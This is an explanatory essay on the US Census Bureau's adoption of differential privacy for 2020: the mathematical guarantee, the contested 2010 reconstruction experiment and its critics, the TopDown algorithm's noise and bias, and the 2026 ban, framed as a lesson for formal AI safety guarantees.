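# Introducing formal AI safety guarantees when the costs are contested: lessons from differential privacy in the US census

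## Census confidentiality and the differential privacy guarantee

The US Census Bureau counts the country's population every ten years, and federal law requires it to keep each person's answers confidential. For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced its previous privacy method, whose strength nobody had quantified, with differential privacy, which adds random noise to figures before publication and provides a mathematically proven limit on how much any one person's answers can affect the published results. The noise distorted some figures more than others. Lawsuits followed, and in June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned the method.

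Differential privacy is one type of formal guarantee, a bound on a defined kind of harm or failure, proved mathematically under stated assumptions. Researchers have proposed such guarantees for AI systems too, and a few are already in use. Unlike most of those proposals, differential privacy in the census has been deployed across a whole country, with a long public record of who objected and why. It is therefore evidence about what happens when an institution adopts a provable protection whose drawbacks fall unevenly and are hard to check.

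### What the tables are for and what the law forbids

The 2020 census covered more than 331 million people. Its results determine how many seats each state holds in the House of Representatives (apportionment), states often use them to draw electoral districts (redistricting), and they inform the allocation of hundreds of billions of dollars in federal funding, according to the Census Bureau's handbook for data users, *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021). Apportionment requires only fifty state totals, while redistricting requires counts by race, ethnicity and voting age for every census block, the smallest census unit. There are about 8 million blocks, some with fewer than ten residents. The National Academies' expert panel review, *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), adds that many small governments have no other reliable source of population data.

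Section 9 of *Title 13* of the U.S. Code limits the publication of such detail. It forbids officials to use census answers for anything but statistics, to let outsiders examine individual returns, or to make "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. Congress did not define "identify". The National Academies point out that the word could cover only names and addresses, personal characteristics such as age and race, or even facts about a whole group. The Census Bureau takes a broad view. Its FAQ page, *Disclosure Avoidance*, endorses official guidance that a combination of gender, race, date of birth and location may identify someone without a name.

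The handbook illustrates the danger with a man named Bob, who lives alone on his block and reported his race as "Some Other Race Alone". Without some protection, anyone who knows his address could find his answer in the block's table, because the table would show only one person. Few people have a block to themselves, but the Census Bureau fact sheet *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) reports that about 57 percent of the people counted in 2010 were the only ones on their block with their combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity.

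### Swapping

The Bureau earlier protected confidentiality by withholding tables. In 1970 it suppressed those that covered fewer than five households. Users disliked how much data was suppressed in 1980, and from 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. Staff picked out households that stood out from their neighbours, paired each with a household elsewhere that matched it on size and number of adults, among other things, and exchanged the two locations before making any tables. Every block therefore kept its true number of people and of adults, but the races or ages shown for it might belong to a household somewhere else. The Population Reference Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* gives an example from the 2010 data, in which a white married couple on Liberty Island, New York, was swapped with an Asian household.

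The Bureau kept both the swap rate and the matching rules secret. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) sets out the standard reasoning that any household might have been swapped and outsiders don't know which ones were, so a record that seems to reveal Bob may describe a stranger. The protection consists of that doubt, which shrinks if an attacker learns the details of the procedure. If Alice, the handbook's name for the attacker, knew that households like Bob's were seldom swapped, she could treat the table as accurate.

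Because of secrecy, users also could not assess how swapping had affected the published data, as the Census Bureau concedes in the handbook. They seem not to have worried much; the National Academies report that swapped data passed users' own tests of plausibility. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010 and that their inaccuracies were also much easier to see, which made people angry. He is a privacy researcher who opposes the ban, so his account of the critics' motives needs some caution. But his point about visibility holds whatever their motives were, because people judged the new tables against a baseline that contained errors of unknown size.

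### The definition

A simulated attack on its own 2010 tables persuaded the Bureau that swapping no longer gave enough protection, and it turned to a definition that computer scientists had first published in 2006. The journal version, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, starts from two databases, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains one additional person. Such databases are neighbours. Let M be a procedure that turns a database into published output with some randomness along the way, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

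Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S).

Either neighbour can be x, so the ratio of the two probabilities always lies between e^−ε and e^ε. With ε at 0.1, one person's presence can raise the chance of any given publication by at most about 11 percent. With ε at 1, the limit is a factor of 2.7. With ε at 0, the output could not depend on the data at all and would be useless. Some versions of the definition treat databases as neighbours when one person's record has been changed, rather than added or removed. A change amounts to one removal plus one addition, so the same procedure has a bound of 2ε under those versions. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it refers to.

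The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, not just on average over the population. Dwork and colleagues explain why with a procedure that publishes each person's complete record with some tiny probability and otherwise leaves it out. The average risk is small, but a few people may have their full records exposed. They reject this as a "lottery". The procedure fails their definition at every finite ε because a record missing from x′ has zero probability of appearing in the output from x′, and any multiple of zero is still less than the record's probability of appearing in the output from x.

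Many applications use a looser form with a second parameter, δ:

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

The lottery also shows how small δ has to be. A procedure that publishes each record with probability δ satisfies the looser form even when ε is zero. So in a country of 331 million people, a δ of three in a billion would allow about one person's full record to be published per release. Dwork and colleagues therefore want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the database. The Bureau's final system used a related variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy.

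Neither inequality depends on what an attacker knows or how much computing power she has, so the protection does not require a secret method. The Bureau could publish its code and withhold only the random draws. The inequalities also do not include accuracy. Dwork and colleagues note that two procedures with the same ε can differ in how well they estimate the same quantity. The proof gives each person the same privacy guarantee but does not determine whose figures become less accurate as a result.

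### One small count at two values of ε

Suppose a block has eight residents of some group and the Bureau wants to publish that number. Adding or removing one person changes the count by one. Dwork and colleagues prove that for such a count it is enough to add a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero and a standard deviation of √2/ε, and its height falls off as e^(−ε·d), where d is the distance from zero. If the true count were seven instead of eight, the curve would shift by one, and its height at any point would change by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

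| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| Range that holds 95% of published values | 5 to 11 | −22 to 38 |
| Chance of a negative published count | 0.02% | 22% |
| Highest confidence Alice can reach that Bob is in the count | 73% | 52% |

The last row assumes that Alice is unusually well informed. She knows the other seven people and starts with even odds that Bob is the eighth. At ε = 0.1, she and everyone else who looks at that block learn almost nothing from the published figure. At ε = 1, the figure is usable for many purposes, but Alice may end up fairly confident, though not certain, about whether Bob is the eighth.

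Under the plain Laplace method, the size of the noise depends on ε and not on the size of the count, so relative error is larger for small places and small groups. An error of 30 makes a count of eight meaningless, but it is less than half a percent of the population of a town of 8,000. This happens even without the complications of the real census system.

### Composition and the privacy budget

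Bob appears in more than one published figure, and each one reveals something about him. Differential privacy provides a rule for bounding the total disclosure. If one procedure has a bound of ε₁ and another, with its own independent noise, has a bound of ε₂, then publishing both results has a bound of ε₁ + ε₂. This property, called composition, holds even when the publishers do not coordinate. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with some patients in common. If each runs its own ε-differentially private study, the shared patients still have a guarantee, at 2ε. Many other definitions of privacy have no such rule, so their users cannot calculate the combined effect of a series of releases.

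The sum includes only the figures that one person can affect. Bob lives on one block, so publishing all 8 million block counts with noise at ε adds ε to the sum once. Publishing noisy totals for neighbourhoods and counties as well increases the sum, because Bob is counted in those too. Calculations that use only the noisy figures add nothing, a property called post-processing.

Under composition, the ε values of separate statistics add up, so the agency fixes a total, the privacy budget, and divides it among the statistics it intends to publish. If the total is 1 and ten counts all include Bob, equal shares give each count 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 14.1. If the agency instead gives the most important count 0.55, the noise there falls to 2.6, and the other nine, with 0.05 each, have noise of 28.3. The overall guarantee is the same in both cases. Adding a table, or making one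 group's figures more accurate, therefore makes the other figures less accurate unless the total goes up. The mathematics does not determine the total. Dwork and colleagues call ε "a parameter chosen by policy", and the Census Bureau describes its own choice in much the same way.

### What the guarantee covers

Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even if she had not taken part, so the harm comes from the finding and not from her participation. Differential privacy limits only harm from participation, since preventing harm from findings would mean forbidding the study itself.

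The handbook gives a census example. Alice knows only that Bob lived in Montana in 2010, where 89.4 percent of residents reported their race as white alone. She guesses that he did too, and she is probably right. His own form was one of 989,415 and made practically no difference to her guess. If Bob instead lived alone on his block, his form would be the only evidence from that block. Differential privacy limits what Alice can learn in the second case but not in the first. On a block where nearly everyone gives the same answers, a correct guess about one person may depend partly on that person's form and partly on the neighbors' forms, so it is hard to say what a successful attack on the tables proves.

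Differential privacy only loosely matches the requirements of Title 13. Section 9 sets a yes-or-no rule that prohibits publications from which someone's data can be identified, whereas ε varies continuously, and the statute implies no particular value for it. The guarantee also covers only published output, not misuse or theft of the returns inside the Bureau, which other parts of the law address.

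The guarantee also has limits within its scope. The bound of ε applies to one person, and for a group of k people it grows to kε. For a family of five who share a characteristic, the bound is 5ε. At ε = 1, that is a factor of e^5, or about 148, compared with about 2.7 for one person. The Bureau also published some figures, called invariants, without noise, including each state's population and the number of housing units on each block. Bailie and colleagues stress that the standard definition does not allow for invariants and that they remove the protection for whatever they reveal, so the 2020 guarantee holds only relative to them.

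### From the announcement to the ban

Most of the dates below come from the National Academies and the background section of a 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce*.

- **December 2018:** The Bureau announces that it will use differential privacy for the 2020 census.
- **November 2020:** It settles which figures it will publish without noise.
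- **April 2021:** Its chief scientist, John Abowd, files a declaration in Alabama's lawsuit against the Department of Commerce.
- **26 April 2021:** The Bureau releases the state totals for apportionment, exactly as counted.
- **12 August 2021:** It releases the redistricting file, the first 2020 census data with the new noise.
- **25 May 2023:** The main file on age, households and housing comes out, nearly two years later in the cycle than its 2010 counterpart.
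- **15 September 2025:** Republican groups in Florida sue over the method.
- **3 February 2026:** The Florida court dismisses their suit as too late.
- **4 June 2026:** The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) takes effect and bars noise, including swapping, from new statistical products.

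## The dispute over whether the guarantee was needed

The Bureau adopted differential privacy because it believed that outsiders could reconstruct individual people's answers from its 2010 tables. Critics replied that the Bureau had mistaken lucky guesses for a threat. The two sides argued for years over one experiment, and much of their disagreement is about which people to count.

### How totals give away records

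The theory goes back to the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who in 2003 studied a database with one secret fact about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain illness. An attacker may ask how many people in any chosen set are ill, and each answer is off by at most E. Suppose she asks about every possible set and finds a database that fits all the answers. Some people may be ill in the real database but healthy in hers. The true count for that set is its full size, and the count in her database is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the set has at most 2E people. The same reasoning limits the opposite mistake to 2E people, so she is wrong about at most 4E people in total. If every answer is accurate to within one percent of n, she gets at least 96 percent of the database right. Nobody can ask every possible question about a large population,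 but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of random questions is enough when the errors are much smaller than the square root of n.

Census tables contain a fixed set of statistics, so the theorem does not determine how much confidential information they reveal. A hypothetical block with four residents shows how they can reveal it.

| Published table | Counts |
|---|---|
| Sex by age | One boy, one man, one girl, one woman |
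| Race by age | Children: two White. Adults: one White, one Asian |
| Race by sex | Males: two White. Females: one White, one Asian |

No table gives race, sex and age together, but only one set of four people fits all three tables. The Asian resident is an adult according to the second table and female according to the third, and the first table has only one woman, so that woman is the Asian resident. If Alice knows that Carol is the only woman on the block, she now knows how Carol answered the race question. Without the third table, the Asian resident could also have been the man, so two sets would have fit.

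### The 2010 experiment

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what the Bureau did. The 2010 census yielded more than 150 billion published statistics. The team used about 5 billion of them, from 34 sets of tables on sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, and left out everything about households. They turned each published count into an equation and used commercial optimisation software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations. The set had 308,745,538 records, one for every person counted.

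They then compared these records with the confidential responses, and 46.6 percent matched on block, sex, exact age, race and Hispanic origin. Exact age was the hardest to match because most block tables give ages only in groups such as 25 to 29. With ages sorted into 38 groups, 91.9 percent matched.

The team also worked out how far two solutions could differ. In 70 percent of occupied blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables once ages are grouped. One of these blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, including only one man aged 67 to 69, who was White in a mostly Black block. Anyone can run this check on public data, so an attacker would know which blocks she had solved. But she would have recovered records from the swapped file, because the Bureau made its tables from that file. The swapped file agreed with the real responses for 96.4 percent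 of people nationally, but for only 74 percent in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

The rebuilt records had no names, so the Bureau took names from four commercial vendors' lists, which dated from around 2010 and also gave addresses, sexes and birth dates. When a person on the lists matched a rebuilt record on block, sex and age, the team attached the record's race and Hispanic origin to the person's name. Each such match was a putative re-identification, and it was confirmed if the census had counted the same person on that block with the same characteristics. The commercial lists produced 166.1 million putative matches, of which 68.5 million were confirmed. In a second run, the team simulated very good outside data by giving the attacker identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census responses themselves. That run produced 267.8 million putative matches, of which 208.5 million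 were confirmed.

The figures that usually appear in the debate are lower and come from Abowd's 2021 court declaration. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) quotes its claim that the 2010 tables exposed at least 52 million people and potentially 179 million. The lower figure assumes an attacker with the commercial lists. The higher one assumes an attacker with census-quality data, as *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census' motivation for using differential privacy* (Hullman, 2021) explains. The range of 50 to 180 million people exposed in *Denoising the US Census* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore reflects two attackers with different information, not a margin of error. The commercial lists were poor, and only 37 percent of their entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. The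 later paper's totals are higher at both ends, probably in part because it accepts any match within an age group, where the 2021 version allowed a difference of one year.

### What guessing achieves

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guesswork. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people drawn from the national distribution of age and sex. When they then drew random combinations of age and sex, someone on the block matched 52.6 percent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and Hispanic origin on their block is correct for 77.8 percent of people. Together the two steps give a match rate of 40.9 percent, not far below the 46.48 percent the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction. They also found that large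 blocks had about three times the match rate of small ones, although small blocks should be the easiest to reconstruct.

The simulation's scoring favoured guessing because it counted a hit if anyone on the block matched, so ten guesses of "woman, 40" could all hit the same woman. Abowd and colleagues criticise this and let each real person count only once. In their own comparison, they took the published counts by sex and age for each block and assigned everyone the block's most common race and Hispanic origin. This stricter comparison still gave much the same result.

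| Attacker's outside data | Confirmed, 2021 declaration | Confirmed, 2023 paper | Confirmed by guessing the most common race and origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lists | 52 million | 68.5 million | 76.3 million |
| Census-quality data | 179 million | 208.5 million | 205.1 million |

With the commercial lists, guessing did better than the reconstruction. The critics were therefore right about the totals, which include everyone whose race an attacker could have inferred from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues themselves say the national rates are difficult to interpret as confidentiality violations. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, argues that guessing the majority race is not an attack, because the Bureau intends its tables to show each block's majority race.

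### People who differ from their neighbours

Guessing a block's most common race and Hispanic origin gives the wrong answer for anyone who differs from it. Abowd and colleagues therefore picked out people who differed in this way, were the only ones of their sex and age group on the block, and lived on a block with only one solution. About 3.4 million people met all three conditions. If one of them had not filled in a form, the tables would have contained no clue to that person's race and Hispanic origin. The next table gives the results for an attacker with census-quality data.

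| Method | People matched | Correct race and origin |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the block's most common race and origin | 2.42 million | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's makeup | 2.42 million | 20.2% |
| Reconstruct from the real 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 95.2% |
| Reconstruct after swapping half of all households | 2.01 million | 77.9% |
| Reconstruct after applying the 2020 system to 2010 data | 0.67 million | 21.8% |

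This is the Bureau's best evidence, and the random-guessing objection does not weaken it. Swapping had protected more than a quarter of the group from the attack, but it gave the other 2.4 million almost no protection. The 2020 system reduced the attacker's accuracy to about that of a proportional guess.

The reconstruction's advantage over guessing extended beyond this group. About 24 million people lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from their block's most common race and Hispanic origin. More than half of the reconstruction's matches for these people were correct, a rate at least 32.6 percentage points higher than a proportional guess would achieve.

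The test still favours the attacker somewhat. The team sorted people by their true race, which an attacker would not know beforehand. With the commercial lists the success rate was again about 95 percent, on 587,000 matches, but that run included only people the lists had placed on the right block. A real attacker could not have separated those entries from the many with a wrong address. Ruggles, in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, cites a statement by Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, that more than half of the matches were wrong and that "an external attacker has no means of confirming them". Abowd replied that an attacker could check some in the field. Ruggles thought she would give up once she saw how many were wrong.

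They also disagreed about the smallest blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the 2021 reconstruction was right for just over 20 percent of records, while random guesses of age and sex alone were right 2.6 percent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper considered an error rate of nearly 80 percent too high for the data to be useful, and suggested that much of it came from having to pick an exact age within a five-year group. If so, most of the errors were in age, not race. In the later paper, 74 percent of records in these blocks match once ages are grouped. Ruggles acknowledged that tiny blocks may pose a risk now that the Bureau no longer swaps households, and suggested merging them with larger ones.

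### One solution or many

Muralidhar argued that the Bureau had found just one of a practically infinite number of possible reconstructions. His example is a tract (an area made up of many blocks) in Laramie County, Wyoming, where 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 lived on nine blocks. The tract table gives their exact ages: one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. The block tables do not show which of these ages belong to which block, so there are 308,880 ways to distribute them. He built ten reconstructions for all 338 men of that age group in the tract and matched each reconstruction to a stand-in for the confidential file. On average, two reconstructions gave a record the same name only 16 percent of the time, and no record had the same name in all ten.

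That objection is sound for matching on exact age, but an attacker can match on age group instead. In 26 cases a block had only one man aged 25 to 29, and matching on age group would have given him the same name in all ten reconstructions. The count of 97 million people in blocks with a single solution also uses age groups, so Muralidhar's many solutions do not affect it.

In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) later made a different criticism, that most of the reconstruction needed no sophisticated software. They write that for over 90 percent of the population, anyone can get sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin from the tables with a little subtraction. This undercuts the Bureau's statement that advances in technology had weakened the old protection. But the attack's simplicity does not make the tables any safer, and Abowd and colleagues see it as a reason for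 more concern.

Muralidhar and Ruggles also call the Bureau's confirmation step circular. If ten non-Hispanic White women aged 22 to 24 live on one block, the procedure attaches their names to ten identical records in arbitrary order and then confirms all ten. They say that only people who are unique by sex and age group, 17.4 percent of the population, could count as identified. That follows if identification means tying one record to one person. However, an attacker does not need to know which record belongs to whom, since all ten women gave the same answer. On the other hand, the attacker could have guessed any one woman's answer from the other nine, so by the Bureau's own test of what a person's participation adds, the table has reduced each woman's privacy very little.

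### Ranking the guesses

Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, tried to answer the complaint that an attacker cannot tell which reconstructed records are correct. Their program starts with random records, adjusts them until their totals come close to the published ones, and repeats this many times. It then ranks each combination of characteristics by how often it appears. They tested it on a stand-in for the 2010 data, released by the Bureau, using one tract from each state. When they ignored the block and looked only for records in the tract, more than 90 percent of the top-ranked combinations were real, even in a list half as long as the number of distinct combinations in the tract. That was better than guessing from national, state or county data, but not from a random half of the tract's own records. Sallie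 Keller, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and Abowd, her predecessor, endorsed the conclusions in a 2023 article, "Database Reconstruction Does Compromise Confidentiality".

In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) reran the code and counted how many people shared each combination of characteristics. The top-ranked combinations were the most common, and those that rarely turned up in the reconstructions were almost never rare in the data. Dick and colleagues replied that sharing a combination with others doesn't protect people, because if two men share every characteristic, anyone who recovers their shared record learns private facts about both. Sánchez and colleagues answered that the program also invents between 4 and 48 times as many combinations as exist, so an attacker would find several conflicting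 answers for the same man. The ranking shows that someone without the confidential file can tell which records are likely to be real. But it is most reliable for people who resemble many others around them, and the exact solutions are better evidence of danger to people who don't.

### Why doubters would accept no loss of accuracy

Ruggles and Van Riper saw no credible threat from the old tables, so they reasoned that adding noise would bring no benefit and that even a small error would be a loss. They expected the new method to add error to every figure below the state level and make the census much less useful for social, economic and health research.

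Critics of the guarantee also defined harm differently. According to the history *It's None of Their Damn Business*, the Bureau's aim from 1970 to 2010 was to stop outsiders from positively identifying who had given a particular response, and no one is known to have done so with data from the decennial census. By that standard, the old methods had worked. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence, because anyone who used the tables to identify someone would have little reason to say so.

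Researchers also disagreed about how sensitive census data are. Ruggles and Van Riper note that voter rolls or property records already show most of what the census asks for. Dick and colleagues point out that census data helped identify Japanese Americans for internment in the Second World War. Abowd and colleagues warn that a larger attack could expose same-sex marriages, adopted children or households that exceed the occupancy limit in their lease. They have not carried out such an attack, and Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that it would work, because the block tables do not break down family relationships by age, sex and race together. The harm the Bureau demonstrated is therefore limited to exposing race and Hispanic origin, mainly for people who differ from most of their neighbours.

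The timing made the doubts worse. Muralidhar and Ruggles cite a Bureau statement from September 2017, more than a year before the formal announcement, that the 2020 census would use differential privacy against reconstruction attacks. Outsiders knew about the experiment only from slides and tweets until April 2021, when the count was already over. For more than three years, data users faced a loss of accuracy and could not examine the main reason for it.

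## How the census algorithm turned noise into published tables

Some errors in the 2020 tables came from the random noise that differential privacy requires, and others came from a later adjustment that was not needed for privacy. The Bureau's main program, the TopDown algorithm, first added noise to billions of counts to protect people's privacy. It then adjusted the noisy counts until they described a list of whole people, with no negative numbers or inconsistent totals.

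*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of TopDown that produced the redistricting file. The U.S. Census Bureau also used TopDown for the later file on age, households and housing, according to its *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census*.

### Noisy counts at six levels

TopDown starts from the Census Edited File, the final confidential record of everyone counted, in which the Bureau has filled in missing answers with estimates. For the redistricting data, it uses each person's block and four other facts: whether they are of voting age, whether they are Hispanic, which of 63 combinations of races they reported, and which of eight types of housing they live in. One type is an ordinary household, and the other seven are group quarters, such as prisons, nursing homes, student dormitories and barracks. The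 four facts allow 2 × 2 × 63 × 8 = 2,016 kinds of person, so a list of 2,016 counts describes the population of any area.

The program takes 2,603 counts, called queries, for each area. Of these, 2,016 are the detailed counts, and the other 587 are sums of them, such as the total population or the number of adults of each race. The sums would be redundant if the data were exact, but adding up 2,016 noisy counts also adds up their errors, so a separate noisy total can be much more accurate.

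The algorithm adds a separate random error to every count, drawn from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Earlier versions used a distribution that produced extreme errors more often, and the Bureau switched after finding in tests that the bell curve gave more accurate tables. In the Bureau's variant of differential privacy, a number called ρ measures the privacy budget, and halving a count's share of ρ doubles the variance of its noise.

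TopDown repeats this for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and the 5.9 million blocks that could have residents. Ghazi and colleagues estimate that this produces roughly 16 billion noisy counts, which make up the noisy measurement file.

Abowd and colleagues show that adding noise only to the blocks and summing them, though simpler, lets errors accumulate in the totals for larger areas. If the whole budget goes to block populations and each receives noise with a variance of 1, the national population is the sum of 5.9 million noisy numbers. Its error has a variance of 5.9 million, or a standard deviation of about 2,400 people. If the Bureau divides the same budget equally among the six levels, every count has noise with a variance of 6. The standard deviation falls to 2.4 people for the nation but rises from 1 to 2.4 for a single block.

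### From noisy counts to records of people

The noisy counts for the tracts in a county do not add up to the county's noisy count, and many small counts are negative. The Bureau could not feed such figures into the program that makes the tables, which reads one record per person. In 2017 it had decided that any new privacy method must work within its existing data systems, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022).

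TopDown resolves the contradictions starting with the nation. It finds the 2,016 numbers that come closest to all the noisy national counts, using weighted least squares, a method that squares each difference and gives more weight to counts with less noise. The numbers cannot be negative and must satisfy certain fixed rules. This step produces fractions, so a second step rounds each number up or down to a whole number while preserving the required sums. The national figures are then final. TopDown next fits all the states together so that they add up to the nation, then does the same for the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks.

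An early version fitted all of an area's counts at once. Its population totals had larger errors than the noise added to them would suggest, because they had to agree with many small counts that could not be negative. The final version therefore fits the total first at every level from state to block group, then fits the detailed counts to match it.

Rounding caused a stranger problem, in which a larger privacy budget made the tables worse over a certain range. The fit produced many fractional values, such as 0.999, and the rounding step kept each value close to its original but let errors accumulate in sums of many values. The Bureau solved this by making the rounding step keep important sums close to their original values as well.

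Finally, TopDown writes a file with one record for each person in the block counts. If the counts for a block include three adults with the same recorded characteristics, the file contains three identical records, none of which belongs to a particular respondent. All the tables come from this file, so a figure that appears in two tables is the same in both. However, TopDown handles people and housing units separately, so dividing a small area's household population by its number of occupied homes gives an unreliable average household size.

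Bureau staff also compared the finished file with the confidential one to look for unacceptable errors. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not strictly follow the rules of formal privacy, because any correction would have depended on confidential data without added noise. The reviewers flagged nothing in the redistricting file.

### Invariants and impossible combinations

The full list of invariants is short:

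- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units on each block
- the number and type of occupied group quarters on each block

The Constitution requires an actual count for dividing up House seats. Strictly, only the allocation of seats had to be correct, but the Bureau decided that exact state totals were the clearest way to ensure it. The block figures are invariants because the Bureau treats them as public. It shows local governments how many addresses it has on each block when it asks them to check its address list. A prison therefore appears on the right block with the right label, but the number of people in it is noisy.

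The Bureau kept the list of invariants short partly because each exact figure adds a rule that the fit must satisfy, and too many rules can leave the program unable to find a solution. The Bureau also wanted to protect privacy. In the TopDown paper's terms, an invariant has infinite privacy loss, and the published privacy budget does not include that loss.

TopDown first adds noise to everything and then removes it from the invariants. The rule on post-processing does not cover this second step, because it uses exact confidential figures. Bailie and colleagues therefore proved a modified guarantee, which only compares possible censuses that have the same invariants. For Bob in Montana, it limits what his form reveals about his race. It does not protect the fact that he lives in Montana, because moving him to Idaho would change two state totals. Someone who knew about everyone else in Montana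 could subtract them from the state's total to find out whether Bob lived there too.

Structural zeros look similar in the computation but reveal nothing about anyone, because the Bureau sets them before it collects any data. They are combinations it has ruled out, such as a person with no race or a child living in a nursing home. Some rules combine both kinds of information. For example, TopDown must place at least one person in every group-quarters facility on the list, because these are occupied by definition, but housing units have no such minimum because they may be vacant.

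### The separate hierarchy for Native areas

American Indian and Alaska Native areas fit badly into the geographic hierarchy from state to block. The Navajo Nation, the largest, covers parts of many counties in Arizona, New Mexico and Utah. Calculating its population from the standard units would require adding and subtracting many of them, each with its own noise.

TopDown therefore splits every state that has such areas into two parts at the state level. One part contains all the Native areas in the state and the other contains the rest of the state, and each has its own counties, tracts and block groups. In 2020 this applied to 37 states, so the state level had 88 units, including the District of Columbia. Each state's total population remains exact, but the populations of its two parts are noisy.

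*Geographic Spines in the 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2021), a Bureau working paper, describes three such hierarchies. The third replaces some 240,000 official block groups with about 410,000 custom ones, so that towns and other local governments are easier to assemble. It also separates group quarters from surrounding homes.

These changes moved accuracy from some areas to others. When the Bureau ran the final system on 2010 data, the average error in total population was 1.9 people for a tract but 16 for an official block group, although block groups are smaller. This was probably because official block groups no longer had noisy totals of their own, so the Bureau had to piece them together from other units. The privacy guarantee would have been the same under any of the three hierarchies.

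### Why unbiased noise gives biased tables

The noise itself is unbiased, meaning that errors above and below the true count cancel out on average. The rule against negative numbers then introduces bias.

If a group's 20 members all live on one of ten blocks, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, each of the nine empty blocks is as likely to get a noisy count of −2 as 2. If the Bureau replaced every negative count with zero, it would erase the errors below zero and keep those above, adding an average of 2/√(2π), or about 0.8 people, to each empty block and about 7 people in all. If the level above has already fixed the group's total at 20, those 7 extra people must be subtracted somewhere. A program that subtracted them all from the populated block would leave it with 13.

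TopDown's least-squares fit distorts the counts less. With a fixed total and equal noise everywhere, it subtracts the same amount from all ten noisy counts and sets any that would go negative to zero, which removes many of the extra people from the empty blocks. The populated block still averages only about 18.2 people, and the other 1.8 are spread over blocks where nobody from the group lives. The loss grows with the number of empty blocks. With 999 of them, cutting off negatives would add nearly 800 people, and after a least-squares fit the populated block would have about 15.

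Census data are full of such cases. They include a count for each of 2,016 kinds of person on each of 5.9 million blocks, almost 12 billion counts in all, and with 331 million people, at most 3 percent of those counts can be above zero. In the run on 2010 data, blocks that had housing but no residents gained 2.7 people on average, and half of the blocks with 1,000 or more residents lost at least 26. Errors for similar places tend to go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out when those places are added together.

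In the TopDown paper, Abowd and colleagues note that the same bias affects any method, including swapping, that can turn a zero into a positive number but never into a negative one.

The rules introduce a small bias into block data, but they also greatly reduce the noise. By the paper's formula, the noise that the final settings add to a block's total population has a standard deviation of about 89 people, which would make the figure worthless for a typical block. After the fit, the average error in the 2010 run was under 5 people. The totals from higher levels, the known absence of group quarters on most blocks and the rule against negative numbers together removed most of the random error.

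### What the guarantee requires and what the format adds

Once the Bureau has chosen a budget and a list of counts, differential privacy requires a certain amount of noise, but it does not require the results to be positive, whole or consistent with one another. *An Uncertainty Principle is a Price of Privacy-Preserving Microdata* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm that produces records of people can avoid extra error for every possible population.

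Their proof uses what mathematicians call a packing argument, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose m people all live on one of d blocks. The published figures must show m people in total and no negative numbers, so at most one block can be shown with more than half of them. Imagine an algorithm that gets this block right at least half the time, wherever the people live. Moving all m people to a different block takes m removals and m additions, so differential privacy lets the probability of any result change by a factor of at most e^(2mε). Even when the people live on block A, the algorithm must therefore place most of them on block B with a probability of at least ½ · e^(−2mε), and the same holds for every other wrong block. These probabilities cannot add up to more than one half, so

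e^(2mε) ≥ d − 1.

With 1,000 blocks and ε at 0.5, the group size m must be at least 7. If a group has only six members, every algorithm of this kind fails for at least one location. When the group lives there, the algorithm reports three or fewer members in that block more than half the time.

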